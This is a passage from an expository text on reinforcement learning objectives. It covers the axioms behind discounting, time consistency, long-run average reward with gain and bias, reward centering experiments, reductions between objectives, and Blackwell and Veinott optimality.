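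Stationarity makes the multiple constant, and critics attack it more than any other axiom. HET Website gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. Stationarity requires the same person to prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days, but many people don't. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical condition empirically, because its violations led economists to develop hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls steeply at first and more slowly later.

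Independence of trade-offs seems easier to reject as a standard for a planner, though. A skiing lesson today may be better than a concert if you are going on a ski holiday next week, and worse if you are going to the beach. In a survey of alternatives to summed utilities, Becker and Boyd say that the additive form dominated research because it simplified the mathematics, while economists set aside the question of whether it was plausible.

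### Pitis and discount factors that vary

Koopmans' programmes contain no chance and no actions. Pitis works with prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and assumes that an agent can rank all prospects and lotteries over them. He imposes seven axioms:

1. Asymmetry: the agent never prefers p to q and also q to p.
2. Negative transitivity: if p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r.
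3. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.
5. Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies that lead to identical behaviour from a state are equally good there.
6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for the steps after an action in the same way just before the action and just after it.
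7. Horizon continuity: following one policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the value of never switching as n grows.

The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for choice under risk. They imply that the agent maximises the expectation of some utility U, which is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Dynamic consistency does the rest. Fix a state s and an action a. Before acting, the agent ranks later plans Π by U(s, a, Π), the utility of taking a and then following Π. After acting, it ranks them by their expected utility from the next state s′. Both utilities represent the same ranking, so they can differ only in zero point and unit. Hence

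U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

where R(s, a) is the shift in the zero point and Γ(s, a) is a positive change of unit. This is the discounted recursion, except that nothing makes Γ the same for every state and action. Koopmans' approach rules out such variation through independence of trade-offs. If today's consumption affected how much the future counted, the trade-off between today and tomorrow would depend on what came after.

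Pitis illustrates the difference with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying forever is worth 100 on the low path, 0 on the middle path and 50 on the high path. From the middle path, jumping at once is worth 80, and walking one step first is worth 70. From the high path, two immediate jumps are worth 70, and walking one step first is worth 60.

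These numbers look reasonable, but no constant γ fits them in a model with one state per path. One step along the middle path would have to earn 70 − 80γ, and one step along the high path 60 − 70γ. The first is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying on the middle path forever would have to beat staying on the high one. A discount that varies by path does fit the numbers. A step on the middle path can earn 0 with a discount factor of 0.875, and a step on the high path can earn 25 with a discount factor of 0.5.

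Γ can even exceed 1 in places. Suppose an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time and then jumps to the low one, which is worth 80. With a reward of 25 and Γ = 1.2 on the high path, its utility satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80),

so U = 182.5. The sum is infinite for a run in which the agent never slips, but such a run has probability zero. Earlier theories limited the discount factor to 1 because they required a finite utility for every conceivable sequence, including impossible ones. Pitis replies that a chess player has no need to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever.

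A constant γ is less restrictive if only the best policy matters. For any γ below 1, Pitis constructs rewards under which the optimal values match the true utilities exactly. These rewards may still rank the other policies incorrectly, as with the two upper paths, and this matters for an agent that never finds the optimum.

Horizon continuity is the easiest of the seven to reject in a task without end. For someone who cares about the long-run average, following a good policy for a million steps and a bad one forever after has the same value as following the bad one from the start, unless the good steps have lasting effects. Lengthening the good stretch never brings the value closer to that of the good policy.

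### Bowling and colleagues on the reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies the conditions preferences must meet for this to be true. In the paper, an agent ranks lotteries over finite histories of observations and actions. Four axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern: the agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and continuity.

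These four already provide a reward of sorts. Each transition can earn the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that amount may depend on everything that has happened, so computing it requires a complete memory. A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes the reward depend on the latest transition alone. In terms of utility, it requires that placing a transition t in front of two lotteries A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

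u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Bowling and colleagues state this without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. For example, when γ(t) = 1, an agent facing two equally likely histories doesn't care which one has t added at the front, even though this determines whether the better or the worse history is delayed.

To obtain the recursion, let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0. Then u(t, A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A), where r(t) is the utility of t alone. The fifth axiom is thus very nearly the discounted recursion itself, restated as a preference. Bowling and colleagues also show that, without the upper limit of 1 on γ(t), it is equivalent to a simpler axiom from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh: putting the same transition in front of two lotteries never changes their ranking. This is Koopmans' stationarity with chance added. (The equivalence needs γ(t) above 0.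 At γ(t) = 0, everything after t becomes worthless, so a strict preference turns into a tie.)

As with Pitis, γ(t) need not be constant. It can be 1 throughout, which gives a plain sum, or 0 on the transition that ends an episode. To compare policies in an endless task, Bowling and colleagues call one policy at least as good as another if its first n steps are at least as good for every n from some point on. This covers many undiscounted problems but leaves some policies unranked, such as the two options from the turnpike example, whose undiscounted totals overtook each other at every step.

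The fifth axiom is easy to violate. Suppose a tourist with two days in a town wants to see both museums. After a day at either one, the tourist prefers the other. The axiom requires both of these preferences to match the tourist's ranking of the museums on their own, which is impossible because they are opposites. This too is easy to fix, because the modeller can make the reward depend on which museums the tourist has already visited. Objections to independence and continuity, which come from people who want strict constraints or dislike risk, are harder to answer this way.

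### Keeping to a plan

With constant discounting, the agent never has a reason to abandon its own plan, which is a practical advantage over other ways of weighting delay. Suppose it can receive a reward of 10 at some step or 15 one step later. With weights γᵗ, the later reward is better when 15γ > 10, or γ > 2/3, however far away the choice is. The table compares γ = 0.9 with the weights 1/(1 + t), a simple hyperbolic rule.

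| Steps until the 10 | 10, weight 1/(1 + t) | 15, weight 1/(1 + t) | 10, γ = 0.9 | 15, γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.91 | **1.25** | 3.49 | **4.71** |
| 5 | 1.67 | **2.14** | 5.90 | **7.97** |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | **12.15** |
| 0 | **10** | 7.5 | 10 | **13.5** |

Ten steps ahead, the hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the 15, but when the 10 becomes available immediately, it takes the 10. A trader could charge the agent a small fee to exchange the 10 for the 15 in advance and another fee to change it back at the last moment, leaving the agent with its original 10 minus two fees. Bowling and colleagues describe the same reversal in people who prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but take the $100 once the 100 days have passed.

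The economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem in 1955–56. Let w(t) be the weight on a reward delayed by t steps. The agent prefers a reward b at delay t + 1 to a reward a at delay t when b/a is greater than w(t)/w(t + 1). If w(t)/w(t + 1) differs between two delays, we can choose b/a between the two values, and the agent's preference will reverse as the choice approaches. The agent avoids every such reversal only if w(t)/w(t + 1) is constant, which means that w(t) = γᵗ w(0).

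This argument assumes that the agent restarts its weights at every step, counting delay from the present. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter studied the general case, in which the weights can also depend on the agent's age. The agent is consistent if its later weights are proportional to those it originally gave to the same dates. An agent with a fixed deadline meets this condition because each date keeps its weight of 1 or 0. A receding horizon violates it, which is why the agent in the earlier example kept planning to submit its report after four more steps of rest and never did.

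Even the weights 1/(1 + t) can be consistent if they come from uncertainty about survival. Suppose the agent doesn't know its chance of surviving each step and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its chance of surviving t steps is then the average of γᵗ over that range, which is 1/(1 + t). An agent that has survived ten steps has learned that its chance of surviving each step is probably high, so it gives the next step a weight of 11/12 instead of 1/2. The later 15 is then worth 13.75, and the agent waits for it, as it had planned. The drawback is that the agent's policy depends on its age. It would have taken the 10 if offered the same choice at the start, when its survival chance looked worse.

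People's actual preferences are therefore weak evidence about what an agent should maximise. Someone who regrets taking the $100 may well consider that choice irrational. Pitis cites a review that found little empirical support for discounted utility as a description of human behaviour, but responds that people often violate other principles of rationality too.

### Fairness to later rewards

A remaining objection is moral. If the rewards belong to different generations, discounting counts people for less merely because they live later. At 1% a year, a harm 500 years from now has less than 1% of the weight of the same harm today. HET Website notes that this could justify destroying the environment now if the damage appeared only in the distant future.

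Defenders reply that equal weights are also unfair when the future has no end. Suppose a planner could starve one generation to death to give every later generation a tiny benefit. Without discounting, the benefits, however small, add up to infinity and make the sacrifice worthwhile. Koopmans' sensitivity axiom prevents the planner from ignoring a single generation in this way, which is why HET Website calls it an ethical condition as well as a mathematical one. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* records Koopmans' related finding that a planner can do without discounting over a finite horizon but not over an infinite one, where a discount rate of zero or less leaves no utility function to maximise.

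This reply supports some discounting but no particular amount. It also limits the sacrifice without forbidding it. With γ = 0.99 per generation, a benefit to every later generation has 99 times the weight of the same benefit to the present one, so starving the present generation still raises the discounted total if each later one gains more than 1/99 of what the present one loses. A planner who accepts the reply can choose γ very close to 1, or use only the discount that follows from the risk of extinction. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a harm in 500 years keeps about 61% of its weight and loses the rest only because there may be nobody left to suffer it.

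## The case for long-run averages

If a process never ends, we can judge a policy by its average reward per step, which counts every step equally. Van Roy gives the example of an internet switch that takes up to a hundred million actions a second and whose delays matter for as long as it runs. A discount factor for the switch would have to be very close to 1, but nothing about the switch determines how close. Judging the switch by its average delay removes the need to choose a discount factor.

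The rate of reward can also matter when a short task is repeated. In *Optimal Nudging*, Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson (2015) compare two ways of playing a game that gives a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Cautious play always wins but takes 100 moves, while quick play wins 60% of the time and takes 10 moves on average. Cautious play is better for a single game, with an expected reward of 1 against 0.2. Over many games, quick play is better because it averages a reward of 0.02 per move, against 0.01 for cautious play.

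### The gain

The gain of a policy from state s is its long-run average reward per step:

g(s) = lim (1/n) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁] as n grows.

This limit always exists with finitely many states and a stationary policy, but it can fail to exist if the policy changes over time. Suppose a policy earns 1 for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on. The running average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

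The modeller then has to choose between the lower limit, 1/3, and the upper limit, 2/3. A policy that earns a steady 0.5 is better than this one under the lower limit and worse under the upper. The lower limit is more cautious, because it ignores good stretches that don't last. Latha and colleagues use it, and note that their results about which problems a computer can solve also hold for the upper limit.

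Another problem is that when there are infinitely many actions, there may be no optimal stationary policy. In Van Roy's earlier example, where action a earns 1 − 1/a, taking actions 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn has a gain of 1, but every stationary policy has a gain below 1.

A small maintenance problem shows how to calculate a gain. A new machine earns 10 per step and has an even chance of being worn by the next step. The agent can keep running a worn machine, which earns 4 per step and leaves it worn, or repair it, which costs 5 and makes it new for the next step. If the agent always repairs, the machine is new two-thirds of the time, so the gain is (2/3) × 10 − (1/3) × 5 = 5. If the agent never repairs, the machine ends up worn and the gain is 4. Repairing therefore has the higher gain, but with discounting it is optimal only if γ is above 6/7, or about 0.86.

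### The recursion for gain and bias

*Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) points out that the gain doesn't show which states are better to be in. Always repairing has a gain of 5 from either state, yet starting with a new machine is better. The bias h(s) measures this advantage as the total by which the rewards from s exceed or fall short of the gain before the process settles.

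Over a large number of steps n, the expected total from s is roughly n·g + h(s). Substituting this into the n-step recursion gives

n·g + h(s) = R(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · [(n − 1)·g + h(s′)].

Subtracting (n − 1)·g from both sides leaves the average-reward recursion:

g + h(s) = R(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · h(s′).

For an optimal policy, the right-hand side is the largest value that any action gives.

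Each state has one equation and one unknown h, so g is an extra unknown. The equations still hold if we add the same number to every h, so we can set h to 0 for the worn machine. If the agent always repairs, the equations are g + h = 10 + 0.5h for the new machine and g = −5 + h for the worn one. Their solution is h = 10 and g = 5. Running the worn machine would give 4 + 0 = 4 on the right-hand side of its equation, which is less than the 5 from repairing, so repairing is optimal.

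To get the bias, we shift both values so that their average is 0 when weighted by the time spent in each state. This gives about 3.3 for the new machine and −6.7 for the worn one. If the machine starts out worn, n steps are therefore worth about 5n − 6.7 with repairs and 4n without. Always repairing is worth more from the seventh step on, so in this problem the policy with the higher long-run average is better even over fairly short horizons.

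The bias needs a careful definition when states repeat in a fixed cycle. If the rewards are 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 and so on, the gain is 1 and the running total of rewards minus gain cycles through 2, 1, 0 without converging. Van Roy handles this by discounting the differences and letting γ approach 1, which gives a bias of 1.

Without discounting, a pass of the recursion also no longer always shrinks the gap between two guesses at h, the property that made value iteration reliable. If two guesses differ by 7 in every state, they still differ by 7 after a pass. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) names this as a main reason the theory of learning these values lagged behind the discounted theory. It proves bounds on the speed of learning that scale like the discounted ones, and tests its algorithms on fifteen problems small enough to solve exactly.

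### One recurring set of states or several

Under a fixed policy, a state is recurrent if the process is certain to return to it, and transient otherwise. Recurrent states form classes that the process never leaves once it enters them. Uribe Muriel and colleagues call an MDP unichain if every policy has exactly one recurrent class, and multichain if some policy has more than one. The maintenance problem is unichain because both states are recurrent with repairs, and only the worn state is recurrent without them. In a unichain problem, a policy's gain is the same from every starting state.

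The earlier three-branch example is multichain, because an agent that has entered one branch can never reach another. A single gain cannot satisfy the recursion there, since the first branch would require g = 2 and the second g = 10. The gain has to depend on the state, and the recursion becomes two equations:

g(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · g(s′)

g(s) + h(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) ],

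where the second maximum covers only the actions that achieve the first. The first equation directs the agent towards the class with the best rate it can reach. The second chooses among the actions that preserve that rate. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) builds a similar division into a learning method, which judges actions by the gain in transient states and by a version of the bias in recurrent ones.

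A multichain problem with finitely many states and actions always has a stationary optimal policy. Uribe Muriel and colleagues warn that one may not exist, even though they assume both sets are finite. Multichain problems are harder because they need the extra equation, and because a learner can get stuck in a poor class before it discovers a better one.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, design their test problems that have no resets to be weakly communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some transient states. The best achievable gain is then the same from every starting state, even if some bad policies have several recurrent classes. The simulated one-legged robot Hopper fails this condition because it cannot get up after a fall.

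Uribe Muriel and colleagues cite a proof by John Tsitsiklis that checking whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that works for every MDP. They also cite work that gives an efficient test for the case where some state recurs under every policy.

### What an average ignores

The main weakness of the gain is that no finite stretch of rewards can affect it. The "Decision Processes" section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* compares receiving $1,000,000 and then $1 per step forever with receiving nothing and then $1 per step forever. Both average $1 per step. Similarly, the agent in the maintenance problem could run a worn machine for a million steps before its first repair and still have the best possible gain.

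The average is also 0 whenever the total reward is finite, so it cannot rank policies for tasks that end. If each step gives a reward of -1, a 10-step route and a 1-step route both average 0 once the agent stays at the goal forever with no further reward. Van Roy notes the same problem in Tetris if every game eventually ends.

A common remedy is to compare the bias of policies that have the same gain. The sequence that starts with a million has a bias of 999,999, since only its first reward differs from the gain of 1. The other sequence has a bias of −1, so the two biases differ by exactly one million. For the two routes, the biases are −10 and −1, so the tie-breaker recovers the undiscounted step count. A policy with the highest bias among those with the highest gain is called bias-optimal.

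The gain still has strict priority. A sequence that earns $1.000001 per step ranks above one that earns $1,000,000 at the start and $1 per step afterwards, even though the first sequence takes a trillion steps to catch up, or about 32,000 years at one step per second.

Under an overtaking criterion, one policy beats another if its expected running total is higher at every horizon from some point on. The million-dollar sequence meets this condition from the first step. As we saw with Bowling and colleagues' version, the rule cannot rank the two options in the turnpike example. If we instead average the difference between the totals over longer and longer periods, the differences of +1 and −1 average to 0, so the two options tie. In finite problems, this averaged rule ranks stationary policies by gain first and bias second.

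Even the bias doesn't reflect some delays. If the only reward is a single 5, a policy that receives it now and one that receives it after 1,000 steps both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 5. A Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, would take the 5 now.

### Does the discount factor drop out?

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting is the wrong way to state the objective for an endless task. It builds on an argument in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning.

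The case for long-run averages starts from agents that can't represent every policy. In a large problem, an agent may have to treat many similar states alike, so the policy that is best in every state may not be available to it. One available policy may have a higher discounted value than another in some states and a lower value in others. To choose between them, we need to combine each policy's values into one number, which means giving each state a weight.

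A natural weight is d(s), the share of time that the policy spends in state s in the long run. Let J be the average of the discounted values with these weights. Applying the one-step recursion inside the average gives

J = Σ d(s) · V(s)
= Σ d(s) · R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ d(s) · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)
= g + γJ.

The last step holds because the shares don't change from one step to the next. If the current state is distributed according to d, so is the next one, and the average value of the next state is again J. Hence J = g/(1 − γ). Since 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, J and gain rank policies in the same order, whatever γ is. Naik and colleagues add that any other fixed weights on delay have the same effect if their sum is finite. The hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t) have an infinite sum, so this result doesn't cover them.

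The weights need not depend on the policy, since we could use the probabilities of the starting states instead. The maintenance problem shows how much the choice of weights matters. The table uses γ = 0.5.

| | Always repair | Never repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted value, starting new | 14 | **16** |
| Discounted value, starting worn | 2 | **8** |
| Share of time with a new machine | 2/3 | 0 |
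| Average over the states visited | **10** | 8 |
| Gain | **5** | 4 |

Never repairing has the higher value from both states, so it is better under any fixed starting distribution. But when each policy's values are averaged over the states it visits, always repairing has the higher average, because it spends most of its time in the state with the higher value. The averages are 5/0.5 for always repairing and 4/0.5 for never repairing, which matches the derivation.

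With fixed starting weights, the objective therefore still depends on γ and gives every policy a single number. Maximising that number is an ordinary optimisation problem, so the paper's title is too strong. Naik and colleagues answer that starting weights give too much importance to the beginning of an endless life, since the agent may never see its starting states again. They accept that other fixed weights could be useful in some applications but regard this as a different problem.

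Their answer is persuasive for a data-centre controller that will run for years, because nobody especially cares about its first minute. It is much weaker for an investor who discounts because of interest, since the investor knows their present position and wants to know the value of future income from it.

The derivation also doesn't imply that ordinary discounted algorithms maximise the gain. Q-learning looks for the best action in each state, so with γ = 0.5 it would learn never to repair. Naik and colleagues make the same point with a choice between +1 immediately and +2 after five steps, where a small γ favours the immediate reward.

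Learning is also harder to analyse under a long-run average because each change to the policy changes the weights on the states. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) explains that proofs for discounted problems can rely on the starting distribution to guarantee that every state gets enough weight. Under an average, the influence of the starting distribution fades, so proofs cannot rely on it in the same way.

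### Learning from average rewards

In 1993, Anton Schwartz proposed R-learning, the first algorithm for learning a policy with the highest average reward by trial and error. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) still describes it as the basic algorithm of its kind. It resembles Q-learning, but replaces the discount factor with a running estimate ρ of the gain. After each move, it shifts Q(s, a) towards

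r − ρ + max Q(s′, a′),

so an action looks good only if it does better than the current average. Sridhar Mahadevan reviewed variants of the method in 1996.

Uribe Muriel and colleagues proposed holding ρ fixed while the agent solves an ordinary task in which ρ is subtracted from the reward at each step. In their game, when ρ is 0.015, cautious play earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 per game and quick play earns 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. Because the best total is positive, a rate above 0.015 is possible, and the next guess should be higher. At the best possible rate, 0.02, the best total is 0. The number of tasks to solve grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. In their experiments, the method did as well as the usual algorithms or better.

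More recent work uses the average to improve discounted learning. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward and then learns discounted values as usual. This helps because every discounted value contains a common amount of about g/(1 − γ), which does not affect which action is better. In the cycle with rewards 3, 0, 0, the value of the first state is 11.07 at γ = 0.9 and 101.01 at γ = 0.99. After centering, these values are 1.07 and 1.01.

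One of their main tests is a queuing problem. Jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrive one at a time, and the agent accepts or rejects each depending on how many servers are free. They compared Q-learning with and without centering, over 50 runs of 80,000 steps. The table shows the typical size of the values each version learned.

| Version | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
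| Without centering | 4.78 | 26.57 | 267.91 | 1,434.47 |
| With centering | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Performance got worse without centering when γ was close to 1, but with centering it kept improving up to γ = 1 for a wide range of settings. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward changed how well the uncentered learner did but had little effect on the centered one. The results were similar on tasks such as moving a puck, balancing a pendulum and catching falling fruit.

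Centering is unsafe for tasks that end, because shifting every reward by the same amount can change the optimal policy, as it did with the step count. Centering also requires the average reward of the policy being evaluated. In a seven-state test, that policy had a gain of 0.25, but a simple running average settled near 0.5 because the learner collected its data with a different policy. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the estimate using the learner's prediction errors, which was much more accurate.

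Wan and colleagues tested this version on a larger scale, with 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games. On the robot tasks they used four standard deep-learning methods: DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO. Without centering, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the final reward rate in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and method, though not always by a statistically significant amount, and adding 100 to every reward reduced it in 59. In an endless task, adding 100 to every reward doesn't change how policies rank, but at γ = 0.99 it adds 10,000 to every value, so small errors in estimating this common amount can hide the differences between actions.

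With centering, the average improvement over the 15 robot tasks ranged from 8.5% for PPO to 158% for SAC, measured relative to a policy that acts at random. The SAC average is misleading because one swimming task improved by 2,273%. The other 14 improved by about 7% on average, and the median over all 15 was 3%. On the Atari games, the standard method DQN improved by 10.8% on average. Centering removed the harm from adding a constant, but performance still fell somewhat as γ approached 1, so γ still needs tuning in larger tasks.

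Other methods drop the discount factor. *RVI-SAC* (2024) and *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) both adapt SAC to maximise average reward directly. The second reports better results than three earlier average-reward methods on standard control tasks, but this does not by itself show an advantage over discounting.

Estimating the gain with a neural network can also be unstable. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, trained an average-reward version of Q-learning on the Atari game Breakout. The usual update adjusts the gain estimate by the gap between a prediction and its target, which could make the estimate diverge. They instead used the amount by which the prediction changed after the network's update. The two amounts are equivalent in a table of values, but they can differ in a neural network, and the errors accumulate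 in the gain estimate. The new update prevented the instability and gave better scores early in training. On Pong, where the usual update was stable, the new one also improved reward centering.

Wan and colleagues also compared learners that count rewards after a fall with learners that stop counting at a fall. The robot returned to its starting position after every fall, and the first kind of learner received a penalty of 10 each time. With SAC on a simulated humanoid, the first kind averaged a reward of 8.01 per step and fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, while the second averaged 6.16 and fell 1.4 times. Wan and colleagues suggest that aggressive movement gained more reward than the falls took away, much as quick play did in the repeated game.

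A follow-up experiment casts doubt on this explanation for the humanoid. Raising the penalty for a fall from 1 to 100 cut SAC's falls from about 215 to 2. Its reward per step, before subtracting the penalty, only dropped from 7.64 to 7.61, so most of the earlier falls had been unnecessary.

*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) found that, in other cases, falling does help: Hopper could maximise its average reward by repeatedly diving forward and falling, because a dive is faster than a hop. The original rewards didn't need to penalise falls, since a fall ended the episode and all further reward. After the researchers removed a constant reward and added a penalty for each fall, the learner in the endless task performed as well as one trained in separate episodes.

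## Whether discounted reward contains the other objectives

In the maintenance problem, discounting and averaging chose the same policy once γ passed 6/7. Littman makes the much broader claim that all the other objectives in his scheme "can be viewed as special cases" of expected discounted reward over an infinite horizon, though he adds that specialised algorithms are almost always more efficient. He argues for this only in a footnote, where he suggests copying the states to get a finite horizon and moving the discount factor close to 1 to get an average.

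To test whether discounted reward contains the other objectives, we need a way to convert a problem with each objective into a discounted problem. The conversion may add states or change the rewards or transition probabilities. It succeeds if every policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also optimal for the original.

### Finite horizons

For a horizon of k steps, we replace each state with k copies, one for each number of steps left. Every action leads to a copy with one fewer step left, except the last, which leads to an end state where the reward is always 0. A stationary policy can now choose differently at different times, because the state includes the time. With n original states, the new problem has kn + 1 states, so the mail robot's 20 states become 201 for a ten-step horizon.

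Littman's footnote omits a step. Copying the states limits the sum to k terms but leaves those terms discounted. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the first step is worth more than a reward of 10.5 on the second, although the undiscounted sum is higher for the second. To cancel the discounting, we divide each reward by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps already taken. Any γ above 0 then gives the right policy, but a small γ makes the late rewards enormous. Over 1,000 steps, the last reward is multiplied by 2.7 at γ = 0.999 and by about 5 × 10⁴⁵ at γ = 0.9.

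The conversion is exact, but it doesn't make the problem easier to solve. Backward induction needed about 20,000 multiplications for the robot. A general program that ignores the special structure of the 201 states needs ten passes of about 200,000 multiplications each, a hundred times as many in total.

### Goal problems

We can convert any discounted problem into a goal problem by multiplying every transition probability by γ and using the remaining 1 − γ for a move to a new goal state. By the survival argument, the expected plain sum until the goal equals the original expected discounted sum. Every policy is proper, because the agent eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. Goal problems therefore contain all discounted problems. They also contain finite-horizon problems, because the end state can serve as the goal.

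The reverse conversion needs a condition. Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, assume that some number K limits the expected time to the goal from every state under every stationary policy. Let μ(s) be the longest expected time from s under any policy, and choose a discount factor β that is at least (K − 1)/K and below 1. The discounted problem then has

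cost: c(s, a) / μ(s)

transition probability: P(s′ | s, a) · μ(s′) / (β · μ(s)),

and any leftover probability leads to an extra state with no further cost. These probabilities never add up to more than 1, because μ(s) is at least 1 plus the expected μ of the next state. The expected μ therefore falls by at least a fraction 1/K at each step, which leaves room for β. Along any path, the factors of μ and β cancel, so each policy's discounted cost from s is its original total cost divided by μ(s). The ranking of policies from each state stays the same.

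We can check this on the earlier example, where the agent can pay 10 for an action that always works or 5 for one that works 40% of the time, and then pays 1 to reach the goal. The longest expected time to the goal is 3.5 steps from the first state and 1 from the second, so β can be 5/7. In the discounted problem, the reliable action costs 10/3.5 = 2.857 and has a 40% chance of leading to the second state. Its discounted value is 2.857 + (5/7) × 0.4 × 1 = 3.143, and multiplying by 3.5 gives the original total cost of 11. The same calculation for the unreliable action gives its original total of 13.5.

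Feinberg and Huang's conversion also covers discount factors that vary by state and action, even where they exceed 1, as long as the sums that define μ stay bounded. Pitis showed that no constant γ could reproduce the utilities of the agent on the cliff. The conversion can still produce a constant discount factor in such cases because it divides the values in each state by a different μ(s). This preserves the ranking of policies from a given state but can change how the values of different states compare.

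The condition is much stricter than the one for stochastic shortest path problems because it must hold for every policy. A problem in which a robot can drive back and forth forever violates it, as does any problem with a dead end. This exact conversion therefore doesn't apply to most route planning.

For these problems, we can keep the original costs and use a γ close to 1. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, every step before the goal has a positive cost, and some policy is proper. As γ approaches 1, the discounted cost of a proper policy approaches its undiscounted total, while the cost of a policy that might never reach the goal grows without limit. Some γ below 1 is therefore close enough to make a policy with the lowest total cost optimal, but how close it must be depends on the problem. In the two-route example, γ had to be above 0.988.

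### The expansion near 1

For averages, the key is how a discounted value behaves as γ approaches 1. We can split the expected reward at each step into the gain g(s) and whatever is left over. The discounted gains add up to g(s)/(1 − γ), and the discounted leftovers approach the bias h(s). Hence, for a stationary policy in a finite problem,

V(s) = g(s)/(1 − γ) + h(s) + a term that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

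In the maintenance problem, always repairing had a gain of 5 and a bias of 3.33 for a new machine. At γ = 0.9, the first two terms give 53.33 and the exact value is 53.45. At γ = 0.99, they give 503.33 and the exact value is 503.34.

The expansion explains why a γ close to 1 favours the policy with the higher gain. If one policy's gain is higher by Δg but its bias is lower by Δh, its value is higher roughly when 1 − γ is below Δg/Δh. For a worn machine, repairing has a gain 1 higher and a bias 6.67 lower than never repairing, so repairing has the higher value when γ is above about 0.85. The exact threshold is 6/7, or about 0.857.

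### Blackwell's theorem and Veinott's criteria

In 1962, David Blackwell proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy, one that is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out a short proof:

1. The value of a stationary policy solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients contain γ, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
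2. The difference between two policies' values from a given state is also such a ratio. It is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values of γ.
3. There are finitely many stationary deterministic policies and states, so there is a last value of γ below 1 at which any two policies cross.
4. Above that value, no two policies change order. A policy that is optimal for one γ in this range is therefore optimal for all of them.

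Because the gain dominates discounted value when the discount factor is near 1, a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest long-run average reward. But a policy with the highest average isn't always Blackwell optimal. For example, although receiving a single reward of 5 immediately and receiving it after 1,000 steps have the same gain and bias, the immediate reward has a higher discounted value for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

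Arthur Veinott's criteria fill the space between the two. The vanishing term in the expansion is itself a series in powers of 1 − γ:

V(s) = g(s)/(1 − γ) + h(s) + (1 − γ)·h₁(s) + (1 − γ)²·h₂(s) + …

Veinott's criterion of order −1 compares policies only by gain, and order 0 breaks ties by bias. Each later order breaks remaining ties with one more term of the discounted value's expansion around γ = 1. Delaying the single reward of 5 by 1,000 steps reduces its value to 5γ¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 − 5,000(1 − γ) for γ near 1, so order 1 ranks receiving it immediately higher. Order 2 can separate policies with the same total reward and average delay. For example, rewards of 5 after one step and 5 after three steps tie through order 1 with a reward of 10 after two steps. Order 2 ranks the two separate rewards higher because their combined value is greater by 5γ(1 − γ)².

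Blackwell optimality is the limit of these criteria. In a problem with n states, the classical method for finding a Blackwell-optimal policy uses the orders from −1 to n − 1, so it compares only finitely many terms.

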